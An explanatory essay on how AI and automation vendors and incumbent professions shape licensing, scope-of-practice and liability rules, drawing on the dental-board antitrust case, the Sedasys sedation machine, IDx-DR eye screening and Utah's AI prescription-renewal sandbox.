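# Coalitions between AI developers and incumbent professions in shaping AI rules

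## Licenses, scope of practice and liability, and who gains from each

Occupational licensing requires people to get the government's permission before doing certain kinds of work. In the United States, doctors, lawyers, airline pilots, truck drivers, electricians and barbers need a license. The Bureau of Labor Statistics estimates that about one worker in five holds an active license, twice the share who belong to a union. Software now does parts of this work, such as reading X-rays, drafting contracts and driving trucks. Automation vendors, the companies that sell this software, include AI developers, and their products can reach the public only if the rules allow it. The professions that already do the work have a large say in those rules. The two sides often fight, but they can also support the same rule, through a formal agreement or because their interests happen to align. Such a coalition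 can determine how much AI is allowed to do in a field and who oversees it.

### Three rules and one tooth-whitening kiosk

Teeth whitening is simple. Someone applies a peroxide gel, perhaps shines a lamp on it, and waits. A dentist can do it, but an attendant at a shopping mall kiosk can do it for less money.

An occupational license is a government permission that a person must have to do certain work legally. The dentist has one, but the attendant does not. Unlike a business license, it attaches to an individual worker, who usually has to prove competence first, for instance by passing an exam (Carollo, Hicks and colleagues, 2025, *The Origins and Evolution of Occupational Licensing in the United States*). States also have milder tools. Certification protects a job title but lets anyone do the work, and registration only requires workers to tell the state that they practice. If a company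 sells a phone app that judges from a photograph whether a customer's teeth can safely take the gel, the app has no obvious place in a system built around individual people, because it cannot take the dental exam.

The attendant's missing license matters only if whitening counts as dentistry. That depends on the scope of practice, the set of tasks that the law allows holders of a given license to perform. Doing a reserved task without the license is unauthorized practice, and often a crime. North Carolina's dental statute did not mention whitening, which dentists there took up only in the 1990s, so whether whitening required a license depended on how one interpreted "practice of dentistry". The app raises the same question more sharply. Anyone may sell an assessment of the photograph if it is a cosmetic tip, but the vendor needs a dentist if it is a diagnosis.

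Liability is the legal duty to pay for harm caused by one's work or product. Teeth whitening can burn a customer's gums, or the peroxide can reach the nerve through an unnoticed cavity. A dentist's patient can sue for malpractice, and the court will ask what a competent dentist would have done. At a whitening kiosk, the attendant is liable for ordinary carelessness, and the gel's maker for a defective product or a missing warning. Liability doesn't bar anyone from working, but an operator who cannot find affordable insurance still has to close. If an AI screening app missed the cavity and a dentist approved its result, the injured customer could plausibly sue either the dentist or the app's vendor, and dentists and vendors can bargain over which of them ends up paying.

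### Who writes the rules

State legislatures create licenses and define their scope by statute, then leave much of the daily work to licensing boards, which typically write detailed rules, run the exam, collect fees and investigate people who practice without a license. Most boards consist largely of the people they regulate. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank that wants states to abolish most licenses, counts more than 1,700 boards and reports that the law requires about 85 percent of them to give active license holders a majority. In 23 states, a trade association in effect chooses the nominees for at least one of the boards Cato examined. Cato is not neutral, but its findings describe statutes, which anyone can check.

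Courts interpret scope-of-practice statutes when someone challenges them, and judges developed much of liability law case by case. The federal government plays a smaller role in licensing, though an important one in transport. It licensed ship captains in the nineteenth century, and later, as Carollo and colleagues note, Congress required states to license commercial drivers and nursing assistants in long-term care. Federal agencies also decide which medical devices a company may sell and what public insurance will pay for. A vendor may therefore have federal permission to sell a device that a state allows only members of a particular profession to use.

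### Protection of the public or of the profession

The traditional case for licensing is that buyers cannot judge quality for themselves. A patient can rarely tell a good root canal from a bad one until it is too late, and perhaps not even then. Buyers who cannot recognize quality will not pay extra for it, so careful practitioners lose out to careless ones, and some of the resulting harm falls on third parties. By setting a minimum standard, the state spares customers from having to assess practitioners themselves, which they could not do anyway.

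Stigler (1971) argued in *The theory of economic regulation* that an industry, as a rule, acquires regulation for its own benefit. It can ask the state for cash, control over the entry of rivals, power over substitutes and complements, or price-fixing. Cash attracts newcomers who share it, so any occupation with enough political power will seek control of entry instead. Voters tolerate this because each member of the occupation stands to gain a lot, while each customer loses too little to have a reason to find out about it.

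One of Stigler's examples is trucking, a new technology that was taking freight from the railroads by the early 1930s. By then, every state limited the size and weight of trucks. Texas and Louisiana allowed a payload of 14,000 pounds on trucks that served only one railroad station, but only 7,000 pounds on trucks that served two or more and so competed with the trains. Across the states, Stigler found looser limits where farmers owned many trucks, where rail hauls were long (so that trucks threatened the railroads less) and where the roads were better. The pattern fits a contest between interest groups, though the effect of road quality also fits concern for the pavement.

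Stigler's statistics on licensing were weaker, as he admitted: more than half of the coefficients in his comparison of states were not significant. He did notice that occupations employed by businesses were less likely to be licensed, since businesses have reason to oppose it. States with a lot of livestock relative to their rural population licensed veterinarians later. Software companies can lobby against professions in a way that dental patients do not, so with AI many professions now face an organized opponent for the first time.

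Regulatory capture occurs when a regulator comes to serve the industry it regulates. George Stigler's article made the idea famous but never used the phrase, as Carrigan and Coglianese note in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*. The economist Sam Peltzman, quoted in the Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022), thought the idea fit trucking and occupational licensing but did not easily explain the wave of health, safety and environmental rules already under way when Stigler wrote.

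In *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983), Bruce Yandle, then executive director of the US Federal Trade Commission, described how public and private motives work together to support regulation. Baptists want the state to close liquor stores on Sundays for moral reasons, and bootleggers want the same law because it shuts their legal competitors for a day. Yandle argued that this kind of regulation is most likely to succeed where there is a real public concern whose "solution" also moves money toward an organized group. In *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect* (1999), he added that neither moral appeals nor campaign contributions can secure such regulation alone.

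Yandle also advised paying attention to the form of a rule, which bootleggers care about more than the principle behind it. His favorite example is the 1977 Clean Air Act, which required costly scrubbers on every new coal-fired power plant, even one that burned clean coal. Most environmental groups welcomed the requirement, as did producers of dirty eastern coal, who would otherwise have lost sales to cleaner western coal. An emissions limit might have cleaned the air just as well, but it would not have protected the eastern producers' sales.

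AI vendors can also be the "bootleggers" in Yandle's bootleggers-and-Baptists theory, meaning those who profit from a rule. In *AI's Cozy Crony Capitalism*, an opinion piece in Reason, Yandle applied the theory to Sam Altman of OpenAI, who in 2023 asked senators for an agency to license powerful AI systems. Yandle allowed that the appeal might be altruistic, but noted that licensing could also favor the firms that got there first. The theory identifies who profits from a rule, but a rule can enrich someone and still be good, and those who support it on moral grounds may be right.

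### Why states adopted licensing

Nicholas Carollo, Jason Hicks, Andrew Karch and Morris Kleiner have run the broadest test of the two explanations so far. They hand-coded the text of state and federal laws on more than 250 occupations in the 48 contiguous states from 1870 to 2020. By their count, 5 or 6 percent of workers were in state-licensed occupations in 1950, and more than 20 percent are today.

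They begin with a model. A politician chooses the policy *p* that maximizes

Σ b(*p*) + ψW(*p*),

where the b(*p*) are the contributions that organized professions will make if the policy passes, W is the welfare of society as a whole, and ψ is the weight the politician gives to it. In equilibrium the politician acts as if unorganized people counted with weight ψ and organized ones with weight 1 + ψ. If ψ equals 1, a gain to a dentist in the association counts for twice as much as the same gain to a patient. The profession still has a reason to prefer rules that customers value, because better quality raises demand for its services. But when a license costs the association's members less than it costs the average worker, the politician sets the requirements too high, even if some licensing would be good for everyone. This is the usual situation, since most licensing laws exempt existing practitioners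 from at least some of the requirements.

States more often regulate occupations in which errors are serious, tasks are complex and workers deal directly with the public. A one-standard-deviation rise in either the seriousness of errors or the complexity of tasks goes with a seven-percentage-point rise in the probability of regulation. Yet licensing has also spread to less risky and less complex work. Large states moved first, with California, New York and Texas originating about a quarter of the policies, and neighboring states copied one another. Before 1940, the number of practitioners in a state strongly predicted early adoption, because a licensing board has fixed costs that a small occupation can hardly cover. After 1980, party control of the state mattered more.

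Two further results concern the private motive. The economists used the settlement patterns of European immigrants to predict where new competitors would appear, and found that occupations facing more competition were more likely to be regulated. The probability of regulation also rose by about 20 percentage points within five years of a state professional association being founded. They had founding dates for nine professions, and the rise is clear in at least six. The founding of civil engineers' associations had no such effect, which is revealing because their national society at first opposed licensing.

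The association result probably overstates the effect of organizing alone, because practitioners may well have founded associations to get a law they already thought was within reach. Three years after its founding, the Maryland nurses' association described state registration as the principal work of nearly all such societies. The economists found that probabilities stayed flat before the founding date, but that finding cannot rule out this motive.

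Licensing is also hard to undo. States eventually replaced more than half of their certification and registration laws with full licenses, and permanently repealed fewer than 5 percent of all the policies. Some repeals came after the trade had nearly disappeared, as with horseshoers and watchmakers. If the pattern holds, a rule that reserves a task for humans may stay in force long after the reasons for it are gone.

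### The reply: several purposes at once

Defenders of licensing can accept nearly all of this, because the public can still benefit from rules that a profession supports out of self-interest. Licensing keeps incompetent people away from dangerous tasks, helps buyers know whom they can trust, and lets the state withdraw a practitioner's permission to work. States' choices are at least roughly consistent with these legitimate purposes. Carollo and colleagues found that in 2020 states tended to license work that is both risky and complex, certify work that is complex but not risky, and register workers whose tasks are risky but not complex. They also cite earlier estimates by Kleiner and Evan Soltas, in which consumers valued licensing more, and its net effect on welfare was better, in occupations that many states license.

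Critics answer that the benefits often fail to appear. The Cato Institute says there is no evidence that licensing consistently raises quality or safety, and that boards in several states spend more effort on unlicensed people than on license holders who do bad work. Both sides can be right about different occupations, and averages hide those differences. Carollo and colleagues recount a story from 1952, possibly apocryphal, in which a governor asks a trade's representatives whether they want to protect the public or create a monopoly, and their spokesman replies that they are interested in "a little of each."

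### The dentists lose in court

A dispute over teeth-whitening kiosks led to the U.S. Supreme Court's ruling in *North Carolina Bd. of Dental Examiners v. FTC* (2015). Dentists elected six of the eight members of the state's dental board. According to the opinion, reproduced on FindLaw, dentists complained to the board about the kiosks mostly because of their low prices and seldom because of harm to customers. Eight of the ten people who served on the board in those years had earned substantial fees from whitening. From 2006 the board sent at least 47 letters ordering kiosk operators and manufacturers to stop, many with a warning that unlicensed dentistry is a crime, and the kiosks disappeared. The FTC brought an antitrust case. States are normally immune from federal antitrust law, but the Court held by six votes to three that a board controlled by people active in the market it regulates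 shares that immunity only if the state actively supervises it. A supervisor must review the substance of the board's decisions, have the power to veto or change them, and not compete in the market. Justice Samuel Alito, dissenting, objected that states had always staffed medical and dental boards with practitioners, for the good reason that they know the work, and that nobody could say how many practitioners made a "controlling number". The practical effect on boards has been modest. According to the Cato Institute, no state has since reduced the profession's control of its dental board, and three have increased it. The ruling gives professions that want to keep a task from AI vendors good reason to seek a statute, because a board that orders a vendor off the market on its own authority runs an antitrust risk that a legislature reserving the same task does not. Vendors can lobby the legislature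 too.

### What each side can trade

| At stake | What a vendor wants | What a profession wants | Who can grant it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The right to do the task | Legal permission for its product | Tasks reserved to license holders | Legislatures, boards, courts, federal agencies |
| Money | Payment from customers or insurers | Fees for doing or supervising the work | Customers, insurers, public programs |
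| Access to customers | Referrals from people whom customers already trust | A veto over the machine's output | Professionals themselves, or a rule that requires their approval |
| Harm | Someone else to carry liability | Protection from lawsuits over the machine's errors | Legislatures, courts, private contracts |

Much of this is already on Stigler's list. Liability is the addition, and it matters because both the vendor and the professional can be sued over a machine's mistake. Stigler remarked that butter producers want less margarine and more bread, and professions tend to judge software the same way. If the whitening app is sold directly to customers, it competes with the dentist, as margarine does with butter. If the law requires a dentist to approve each of its recommendations, it complements the dentist's work, as bread does butter, because every use brings the dentist a customer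 and a fee. The vendor gets legal permission, a channel to patients and a co-defendant with malpractice insurance. The dentist can still be sued, so the dentists' association will probably ask for protection from lawsuits next. The customer pays for the approval but benefits only if dentists actually catch the app's mistakes. This kind of protection, called case review, covers one output at a time, whereas system oversight covers the whole product, through testing, audits and the power to suspend it.

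Vendors and professions can have three kinds of relationship over such a rule, and these are easy to confuse. In opposition, the profession tries to keep the task and the vendor tries to open it, as the dentists and kiosk vendors did. The evidence is usually public, such as lawsuits, testimony and cease-and-desist letters. In a trade, each side gives something up and both can live with the result, though they may never meet. A vendor may add an approval step to its product so that dentists will not complain, and the dentists may then let the bill pass. In joint sponsorship, the two openly back the same text or fund the same organization, and both names appear on it.

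The tacit trade is the hardest to prove, because a professional body that stays silent may have struck a bargain or may not have noticed the bill. A change of position after an amendment is better evidence. Relations also shift as the technology does. Yandle observed in 1983 that rules can come to constrain the firms they once protected, as happened to the telephone monopoly AT&T when its regulated business came to offer less growth than the new fields it could not enter. A dentist who wants to run the app in five offices at once may come to see the approval rule as a similar constraint.

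## Sedation and eye-screening machines in American medicine

In 2013 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved Sedasys, a Johnson & Johnson machine that let nurses give a sedative normally given only by anesthesia specialists. In 2018 the agency authorized IDx-DR, software that checks photographs of the eye for diabetic damage without a doctor reading them. Anesthesiologists opposed Sedasys for years, and Johnson & Johnson abandoned it less than three years after approval. Physicians were more receptive to IDx-DR, and the American Medical Association created a billing code for tests of its type. Neither product reached many patients.

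### A drug for specialists only

Most American patients want sedation for a colonoscopy, in which a doctor passes a camera through the colon to look for cancer. Usually, either the gastroenterologist doing the procedure has a nurse give midazolam and an opioid, which leave many patients groggy for the rest of the day, or an anesthesiologist or nurse anesthetist gives propofol, which acts in under a minute and wears off within several minutes. Too much propofol stops a patient's breathing, and its FDA label reserves it for people trained in general anesthesia. The label works much like a state scope-of-practice law. Insurance rules, hospital credentialing and fear of lawsuits also keep other nurses from giving the drug, according to *One year experience with computer-assisted propofol sedation for colonoscopy* (Lin, La Selva and colleagues, 2017).

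Between 2006 and 2015, the share of US outpatient colonoscopies with an anesthesia specialist rose from 16.7 to 58.1 percent, according to *Developments in procedural sedation for adults*. Many of these patients did not medically need a specialist. Soeren Mattke, a researcher at the RAND Corporation, said in *Automation and Anesthesia* (Ready, 2015) that more than two-thirds of anesthesia services in routine endoscopies went to low-risk patients, at a cost of about $1 billion a year. His research was funded by Ethicon, the Johnson & Johnson subsidiary that made the Sedasys sedation machine, though nobody seems to dispute the growth in specialist use. Mattke called the machine "a patch" on propofol's label. It offered gastroenterologists a way to avoid the large trial they would have needed to persuade the FDA that they could give the drug safely by themselves.

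### How the machine worked

The clinician chose a dose rate, and Sedasys calculated a starting dose from the patient's weight, pumped it in over three minutes and then continued at the chosen rate. It tracked breathing, heart rate, blood pressure and blood oxygen throughout. Every few minutes a recorded voice and a vibration prompted the patient to squeeze a handset, and a slow or missing squeeze limited any increase in the dose.

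If oxygen saturation fell to 92 percent, Sedasys sounded a yellow alarm and paused the drug, then resumed at a lower rate once the reading recovered. If breathing stopped or oxygen fell further, it sounded a red alarm and kept the drug off until a clinician restarted it. The machine could lower the dose automatically, but only a person could raise it. A button delivered a small extra dose and locked for 90 seconds after each use. According to the FDA's *Summary of Safety and Effectiveness Data* (2013), the button still worked when a patient had stopped breathing, although the machine displayed a warning.

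### A trial without anesthesiologists

Ethicon's main trial enrolled 1,000 adults at eight US sites in 2007. Researchers randomly assigned 496 to Sedasys and 504 to the usual midazolam and opioid. In both groups, a nurse without training in general anesthesia gave the drugs under a gastroenterologist's direction. The trial was not blinded, so everyone knew which treatment each patient received.

The main outcome was a score that combined how often, how long and how far a patient's oxygen saturation fell below 90 percent. Twenty seconds at 85 percent would add roughly 5 × 20 = 100 points. Colonoscopy patients averaged 17.8 points with Sedasys and 98.8 with the older drugs (p = 0.004). In upper endoscopy, where the camera goes down the throat, the averages were 38.6 and 60.2, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.315). Colonoscopy patients recovered in 2.7 minutes with Sedasys and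 6.3 with the older drugs, and nobody in the Sedasys group had a serious adverse event. However, 12 Sedasys patients (2.4 percent) became more deeply sedated than intended, compared with five (1.0 percent) in the other group. Some did not respond to a painful squeeze of the shoulder muscle.

The trial showed that a nurse with Sedasys kept patients' oxygen steadier than a nurse with midazolam. It could not show how the machine compared with an anesthesiologist giving propofol, which anesthesiologists most wanted to know. When the FDA later asked for a control group with anesthesiologists, Johnson & Johnson objected that the agency had never mentioned the idea before, according to *Johnson & Johnson and FDA Clash Over Rejection of Sedative* in Becker's ASC Review.

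### Refusal, appeal and approval

An FDA advisory panel voted 8–2 for approval in May 2009, on conditions that included a team member who should do nothing except watch the sedation and the patient's airway. *ASA Responds to FDA's Rejection of Johnson & Johnson's Computer-Assisted Anesthesia Device* (Becker's Hospital Review) lists the concerns that the American Society of Anesthesiologists (ASA) had raised with the panel: too little safety data, limits in what the device could measure, and no way for it to prevent or manage a loss of consciousness.

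In 2010 the FDA refused to approve Ethicon's sedation machine, against its panel's advice, and the ASA publicly backed the refusal. The agency's reasons were close to the society's. It thought the episodes of deep sedation were a reason not to widen the group of people who give propofol, and it noted that nobody had used patient outcomes to test whether Ethicon's training program prepared that wider group to handle such episodes. The similarity doesn't prove that the ASA swayed the agency, because the excess of deep sedation was in Ethicon's own data and a cautious regulator could have reached the same view unprompted.

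Johnson & Johnson appealed, and the FDA agreed to reconsider, something it had reportedly done only once before, more than 20 years earlier (Becker's ASC Review's *FDA Reconsiders Approval of Personalized Sedation System*). It approved Sedasys on May 3, 2013, for minimal to moderate sedation of adults who were healthy or mildly ill. Users had to complete training developed by an independent society of anesthesia experts. An anesthesia professional also had to be on site and free to respond to an emergency, and the FDA expected Ethicon to write this into its contract with every facility. This on-site requirement was less strict than professional approval, in which a licensed person must approve a machine's output before it takes effect.

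The FDA meant its requirement for an anesthesia professional to be open to revision, and it ordered two studies that could have ended it. The first was to observe how staff responded to the sedation machine's alarms in 866 patients, and a single confirmed failure to respond would keep the requirement in place. The second was to follow 7,430 patients and count how often an anesthesia professional had to step in to rescue one. Two rescues would keep the requirement, as would one caused by poor training. If one patient in 1,000 needed rescue, about seven of the 7,430 would, and the chance of seeing no more than one rescue would be about half a percent. Passing would therefore have been strong evidence that rescues were rarer than one in 1,000. Few rules that require a professional's presence include such a clear test for removing them, though Utah's pilots of AI prescribing also loosen supervision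 in stages. FDA records list both studies as terminated, so nobody found out whether the specialist needed to be there.

### The anesthesiologists change tactics

Anesthesiologists lobbied for years against Sedasys, Johnson & Johnson's sedation machine. Once approval looked likely, the American Society of Anesthesiologists (ASA) dropped its outright opposition and pushed for restrictive guidelines instead, according to the Americus Times-Recorder's *Sedation device could replace doctors* (2015). After the FDA approved the device, the ASA set up a committee and planned to meet Johnson & Johnson about supervision, training and follow-up studies (Becker's ASC Review, *ASA Launches Response to FDA's Approval of SEDASYS Sedation System*). In 2014 it issued guidance on the device without endorsing it.

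A retreat explains the ASA's change of position at least as well as a bargain does. The ASA softened only when it was losing, and the FDA set the terms of approval, which were a narrow use and a specialist on site. The outcome still looks a little like a trade, because the company accepted those terms and the profession stopped trying to keep the machine off the market. Paul Bruggeman, who ran Sedasys, said the narrow approval was "comforting to anesthesiologists".

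### Why so few hospitals used it

Sedasys cost $150 to $200 a use, the Americus Times-Recorder reported, while an anesthesiologist's fees could add up to $2,000. Virginia Mason, a Seattle hospital and the first in the country to adopt the machine for routine care, paid Ethicon about $50 a case and nothing up front. Only four US hospitals were using the machine in May 2015. In March 2016 Johnson & Johnson announced it was leaving the business to focus on products with more growth, a month after announcing about 3,000 job cuts in its device division (Gapinski, *Ethicon Pulling Sedasys Anesthesia System*). Ethicon said safety had played no part in the decision (Ready, 2016, *Anesthesia Use for Colonoscopy Attracts New Scrutiny*). However, it had begun a recall in the FDA's most serious class in May 2015, because some cleaning methods outside its instructions were degrading the control unit's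 plastic (ICIJ, *Recall of Device Recall SEDASYS*).

Professional resistance is the most obvious possible explanation for Sedasys's difficulties. The FDA approved the machine four years after the panel's vote, and an administrator in Toledo, Ohio, had to overcome staff objections to bring it in. At Virginia Mason, though, the anesthesiologists supported it because there were too few of them to meet demand. Otto Lin, a gastroenterologist there, doubted that the hospital could have adopted Sedasys if they had opposed it. If other hospitals worked the same way, anesthesiologists could informally block the machine at each one, even after the FDA approved it.

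The on-site condition must have hurt too, but some facilities more than others. A hospital already employs anesthesia professionals and can keep one nearby at little cost. A small endoscopy center may not have any, and if it must hire one, it may as well have that person give the propofol. Seven of the eight trial sites were surgery or endoscopy centers, so the condition probably most affected the kind of place where Ethicon had tested the machine.

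Mahmoud and Mason (2018), in *Recent advances in intravenous anesthesia and anesthetics*, blame the failure of Sedasys on the machine itself. It could lower the dose automatically but not raise it, its dosing was too slow for quick upper endoscopies, and it stopped at moderate sedation when patients and doctors often wanted more. Both are anesthesiologists, members of the profession that Sedasys threatened, but their complaint is plausible. Before the machine reached hospitals, Goudra, Singh and Chandrasekhara (2014) had warned in *SEDASYS®, airway, oxygenation, and ventilation* that the frequent need for deep sedation might even raise costs.

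The Seattle results count against this explanation, at least for colonoscopy. In its first year using Sedasys, Virginia Mason completed 98.8 percent of 2,677 colonoscopies with it, compared with 99.0 percent the year before with midazolam and fentanyl. Average time in the recovery room fell from 45.6 minutes to 31. Two patients needed a mask for under a minute to help them breathe, and in one of those cases the doctor called an anesthesiologist, who did not need to intervene. Five of the study's authors had consulted for Sedasys, and they had no complication data for the earlier patients, but moderate sedation was evidently enough to complete nearly all the colonoscopies.

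Payment rules explain more than any of these. Until 2017, Medicare's fee for an endoscopy already included moderate sedation (ASGE's *Key Things to Know When Billing for Endoscopic Procedures* (2017)). A clinic that used Sedasys therefore had to pay Ethicon and received nothing extra, whereas an anesthesiologist billed the insurer or the patient separately. The savings of perhaps $1,800 went to the insurer. By 2015 Medicare officials had noticed that more than half of colonoscopies came with a separate anesthesia claim (AAPC's *Reevaluated GI Procedures Make Coding Moderate Sedation Easy*). Some endoscopists also profited from the arrangement, according to a journal editorial that Ready quotes. Lin and colleagues also blame these incentives, and they hoped that a single bundled payment for each colonoscopy would change them.

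That would account for the slow uptake even if no anesthesiologist had objected. It is hard to separate completely from professional resistance, though, since the profession has reason to defend a separate fee for anesthesia.

After Johnson & Johnson withdrew, Virginia Mason's nurses kept giving propofol, using ordinary hospital infusion pumps and the same dosing and safety protocol. They had treated more than 200 patients this way by the time Lin and colleagues wrote. Patients elsewhere may not have been safer with a specialist in the room. A study of more than 3 million colonoscopies, which Ready describes, found 13 percent more complications within 30 days when anesthesia specialists were involved, perhaps because a deeply sedated patient cannot react when the camera presses too hard. The study was observational, so differences between the patients may explain some of that.

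### IDx-DR reads the eye alone

Diabetes can damage the small blood vessels of the retina, and people often notice nothing until they have lost sight that early treatment could have saved. Doctors recommend regular eye exams, but many people with diabetes skip them. IDx-DR, developed by the ophthalmologist Michael Abràmoff and his Iowa company IDx, brings the exam to the primary care office. An assistant photographs both eyes, and the software checks the quality of the pictures and recommends either seeing an eye specialist or retesting in 12 months. In April 2018, IDx-DR became the first AI system that the FDA allowed to make a diagnosis without a clinician interpreting the image. The company is now called Digital Diagnostics, and the product is called LumineticsCore.

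*Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system for detection of diabetic retinopathy in primary care offices* (Abràmoff et al., 2018) describes the trial, which enrolled 900 people with diabetes and no known eye disease at ten primary care sites. Staff with no experience of eye photography operated the camera after four hours of training. Experts at a reading center in Wisconsin then graded wider and more detailed images of the same eyes without knowing the software's result.

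Of the 819 people with complete results, 198 had more than mild disease, and IDx-DR detected 173 of them, a sensitivity of 87.4 percent. It correctly cleared 556 of the other 621, a specificity of 89.5 percent. The researchers had recruited extra patients with poorly controlled diabetes, who are more likely to have eye disease, and correcting for this changed the figures to 87.2 and 90.7 percent. Both exceeded the preset targets of 85 and 82.5 percent. About a quarter of the 238 people the software referred did not have more than mild disease, and about 4 percent of the 581 it cleared did. Abràmoff had a financial stake in the result, but the standard of comparison was demanding, and unlike the Sedasys trial, this one compared the machine with expert work.

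### Liability for the vendor, a billing code from the AMA

A primary care doctor who uses IDx-DR generally cannot check its answer, because reading retinal images is not part of the job. This makes it awkward to decide who should pay for a missed case. IDx said it would pay if the clinic had used the product as directed, and it carried malpractice insurance to cover this. In 2019 the American Medical Association (AMA), the largest association of US physicians, adopted a policy that developers of autonomous diagnostic systems must accept liability for the systems' misdiagnoses. It returned to the subject in its 2026 liability framework.

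The AMA also owns the set of codes with which American doctors bill insurers. The existing codes for remote retinal imaging were written on the assumption that a person would look at the picture. From January 2021 the AMA's list included code 92229, for imaging with autonomous analysis at the point of care. The vendor gained a way for its customers to be paid, and primary care doctors gained a billable test for whose errors someone else would be legally liable. This was in effect a trade, but it is harder to tell whether anyone negotiated it as one, since different bodies within the AMA wrote the policy and the code.

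Eye specialists also had less to lose than anesthesiologists. Each time a clinic used Sedasys in place of an anesthesiologist, the anesthesiologist lost a fee. IDx-DR refers patients to an eye doctor when it finds disease, and many of them would not otherwise have gone. In terms of Stigler's remark about butter, Sedasys competed with specialists as margarine does with butter, while IDx-DR was closer to bread, which increases demand for butter.

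The billing code did not make the test common. Medicare first let its regional contractors set the price, then set a national rate of roughly $45 for 2022. *Characterizing the Clinical Adoption of Medical AI Devices through U.S. Insurance Claims* (Kevin Wu et al., 2023) found 15,097 claims for AI retinopathy tests of all brands up to mid-2023, while nearly 30 million people in the country have a diabetes diagnosis. Use was concentrated in richer, metropolitan areas with academic hospitals, where patients can most easily see an eye doctor. At $45 a test, a small practice needs a steady stream of diabetic patients to recover the cost of a camera, the vendor's fee and an assistant's time.

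Once IDx-DR is on sale, the FDA relies mainly on rules that apply to the product in general. It requires training for users and a plan that defines which software changes could affect safety, and the vendor must report serious injuries and malfunctions, like any device maker. The FDA ordered no study comparable to the 7,430-patient one it required for Sedasys. Incident reports suit a sedation machine better than a screening test, because everyone in the room notices when a patient stops breathing. A patient wrongly cleared by IDx-DR goes home reassured and may lose sight years later without anyone connecting it to the test. A clinic could catch such cases by sending a sample of the people it clears to an eye specialist, but the $45 does not cover the cost.

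## Utah's pilots of AI prescribing

In January 2026 Doctronic, a telehealth company, began using AI to renew prescriptions for people in Utah. Doctors approve every renewal at first, but the company's agreement with the state allows the software to take over in stages. Legion Health has since signed a similar agreement for renewals of psychiatric drugs, and Nolla Health has signed one for first-time acne prescriptions. The FDA reviewed Sedasys and IDx-DR before they reached patients, whereas a small state office made the decision on Doctronic. The chair of the medical licensing board says its members learned of that decision from the news.

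### What the sandbox waives

A regulatory sandbox is a program in which a state waives certain laws so that a company can test a product under agreed conditions. Utah's legislature set one up for AI in 2024 and created the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, within the Department of Commerce, to run it. According to the office's *Frequently Asked Questions*, it is supposed to study how people use AI, protect the public and foster innovation, goals that will sometimes conflict. The office can waive a rule only if the agency that normally enforces it also signs the agreement. For medicine, that is usually the state's Division of Professional Licensing. An agreement lasts at most 12 months, and the office can extend it twice.

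The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) contains Doctronic's terms. The parties had signed it by October 24, 2025, despite the word "Draft" in its title. The division promised not to treat the software's prescription renewals as unlicensed practice. It also agreed to treat the software as meeting several rules for telehealth providers if Doctronic follows an agreed procedure, and it exempted the software from keeping medical records and making them available to patients.

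Another waiver protects Doctronic's doctors, one of whom is named as the prescriber on every renewal. The division will not discipline a doctor merely for being named, provided the doctor has no direct contact with the patient. This seems to conflict with the office's assurance, in its answers to the public, that the licensing standards for the responsible clinicians are "untouched". The agreement does not change patients' right to sue, so a named doctor might face a malpractice claim over a renewal but no threat to their license.

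### From the patient to the pharmacy

The patient opens a free account, proves their identity through an outside service, and uploads a photo of the pill bottle or an old label. The software reads the drug and dose from the photo and checks that the name matches. It then searches Surescripts, a national prescription database, for anything more recent. If the dose there is different, the case goes to a doctor.

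The chatbot then asks what the drug is for and whether it still works. It also asks about side effects, allergies, other medicines, recent illness and lab tests. The software compares the answers with clinical guidelines, then either renews the prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days or refers the patient to a doctor. It is not allowed to change a dose or start a new drug. Renewals go to the patient's pharmacy marked as AI-generated, and a pharmacist with doubts can send one back to a Doctronic doctor. Patients can ask for a doctor at any point, and after a limited number of renewals they must see a clinician in person or by video. Each renewal cost $4, according to the law firm Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*.

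Much of this depends on patients' own answers, and patients cannot report problems they have not noticed. In May 2026, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) considered whether to require access to the patient's full health record. It compared the information available to the software with what clinicians normally have when they renew a prescription. That comparison is fair, and it sets a lower bar than a full examination. As Doctronic pointed out in its proposal, clinicians often renew prescriptions without contacting the patient.

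The original list of medications had 192 entries, including mild ones such as melatonin and vitamin E as well as antidepressants, birth control, diabetes pills and blood thinners. It left out controlled substances, and Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* also lists ADHD medications and injectables as excluded. The state later removed flecainide, which treats irregular heartbeats, and butalbital, a barbiturate in some headache pills.

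### Three stages of review

Doctronic's agreement gradually shifts doctors from approving each prescription renewal to monitoring the AI system through a sample. For the first 250 patients, a doctor licensed in Utah reviews each renewal before it goes to the pharmacy. For the next 1,000 patients, doctors review every renewal after it goes to the pharmacy. From then on, they review 5 to 10 percent of renewals each month.

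The state has since tightened the first stage by requiring 250 filled prescriptions for each group of medications before that group can advance. If the groups match the nine drug classes on the list, all nine would need at least 2,250 filled prescriptions in total. Under the old rule, 250 easy renewals of allergy pills and vitamins could have allowed blood thinners to advance too.

Reviews on this scale will find common faults but can easily miss rare ones. A dangerous error that happens once in 1,000 renewals has a 78 percent chance of not appearing among 250 renewals, and about a 29 percent chance among 1,250. The agreement lists things to measure, such as how often doctors agree with the software, but sets no minimum score, so moving to the second stage depends on the office's judgment.

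Each month Doctronic must report how many requests the software accepted and denied, how often doctors agreed, and what patients complained about, and submit a random sample of cases with names removed. It must also report any harm it becomes aware of. This leaves a gap like the one with IDx-DR, because emergency room doctors treating someone for internal bleeding may never learn that software renewed the blood thinner. The third stage includes an annual review of clinical outcomes, but the agreement lasts only 12 months, so it will expire before the first review is due unless the office extends it.

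### Who pays for a mistake

A patient harmed by a renewal can sue Doctronic, and the company must cover any claims against the two state agencies that signed its agreement. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy tells the public that, before enrolling patients, companies must either carry malpractice insurance that explicitly covers AI or insure themselves. Doctronic's 2025 agreement does not include this requirement. However, the office asks applicants for their insurance policy before it signs, according to its *Regulatory Relief Process*, so Doctronic may well have been covered. Self-insurance protects patients only up to the amount the company can pay, which is a concern when the company is a startup.

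Michelle Mello, a health law scholar at Stanford, wrote in JAMA Health Forum that the contract was unclear about Doctronic's accountability for injuries, according to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*. The state later told the medical board that it had updated the pilot's terms and conditions to clarify liability. The state also bars companies from broadly disclaiming responsibility for medical harm in their terms of use. IDx had volunteered to pay for its product's errors, which made liability much simpler for doctors.

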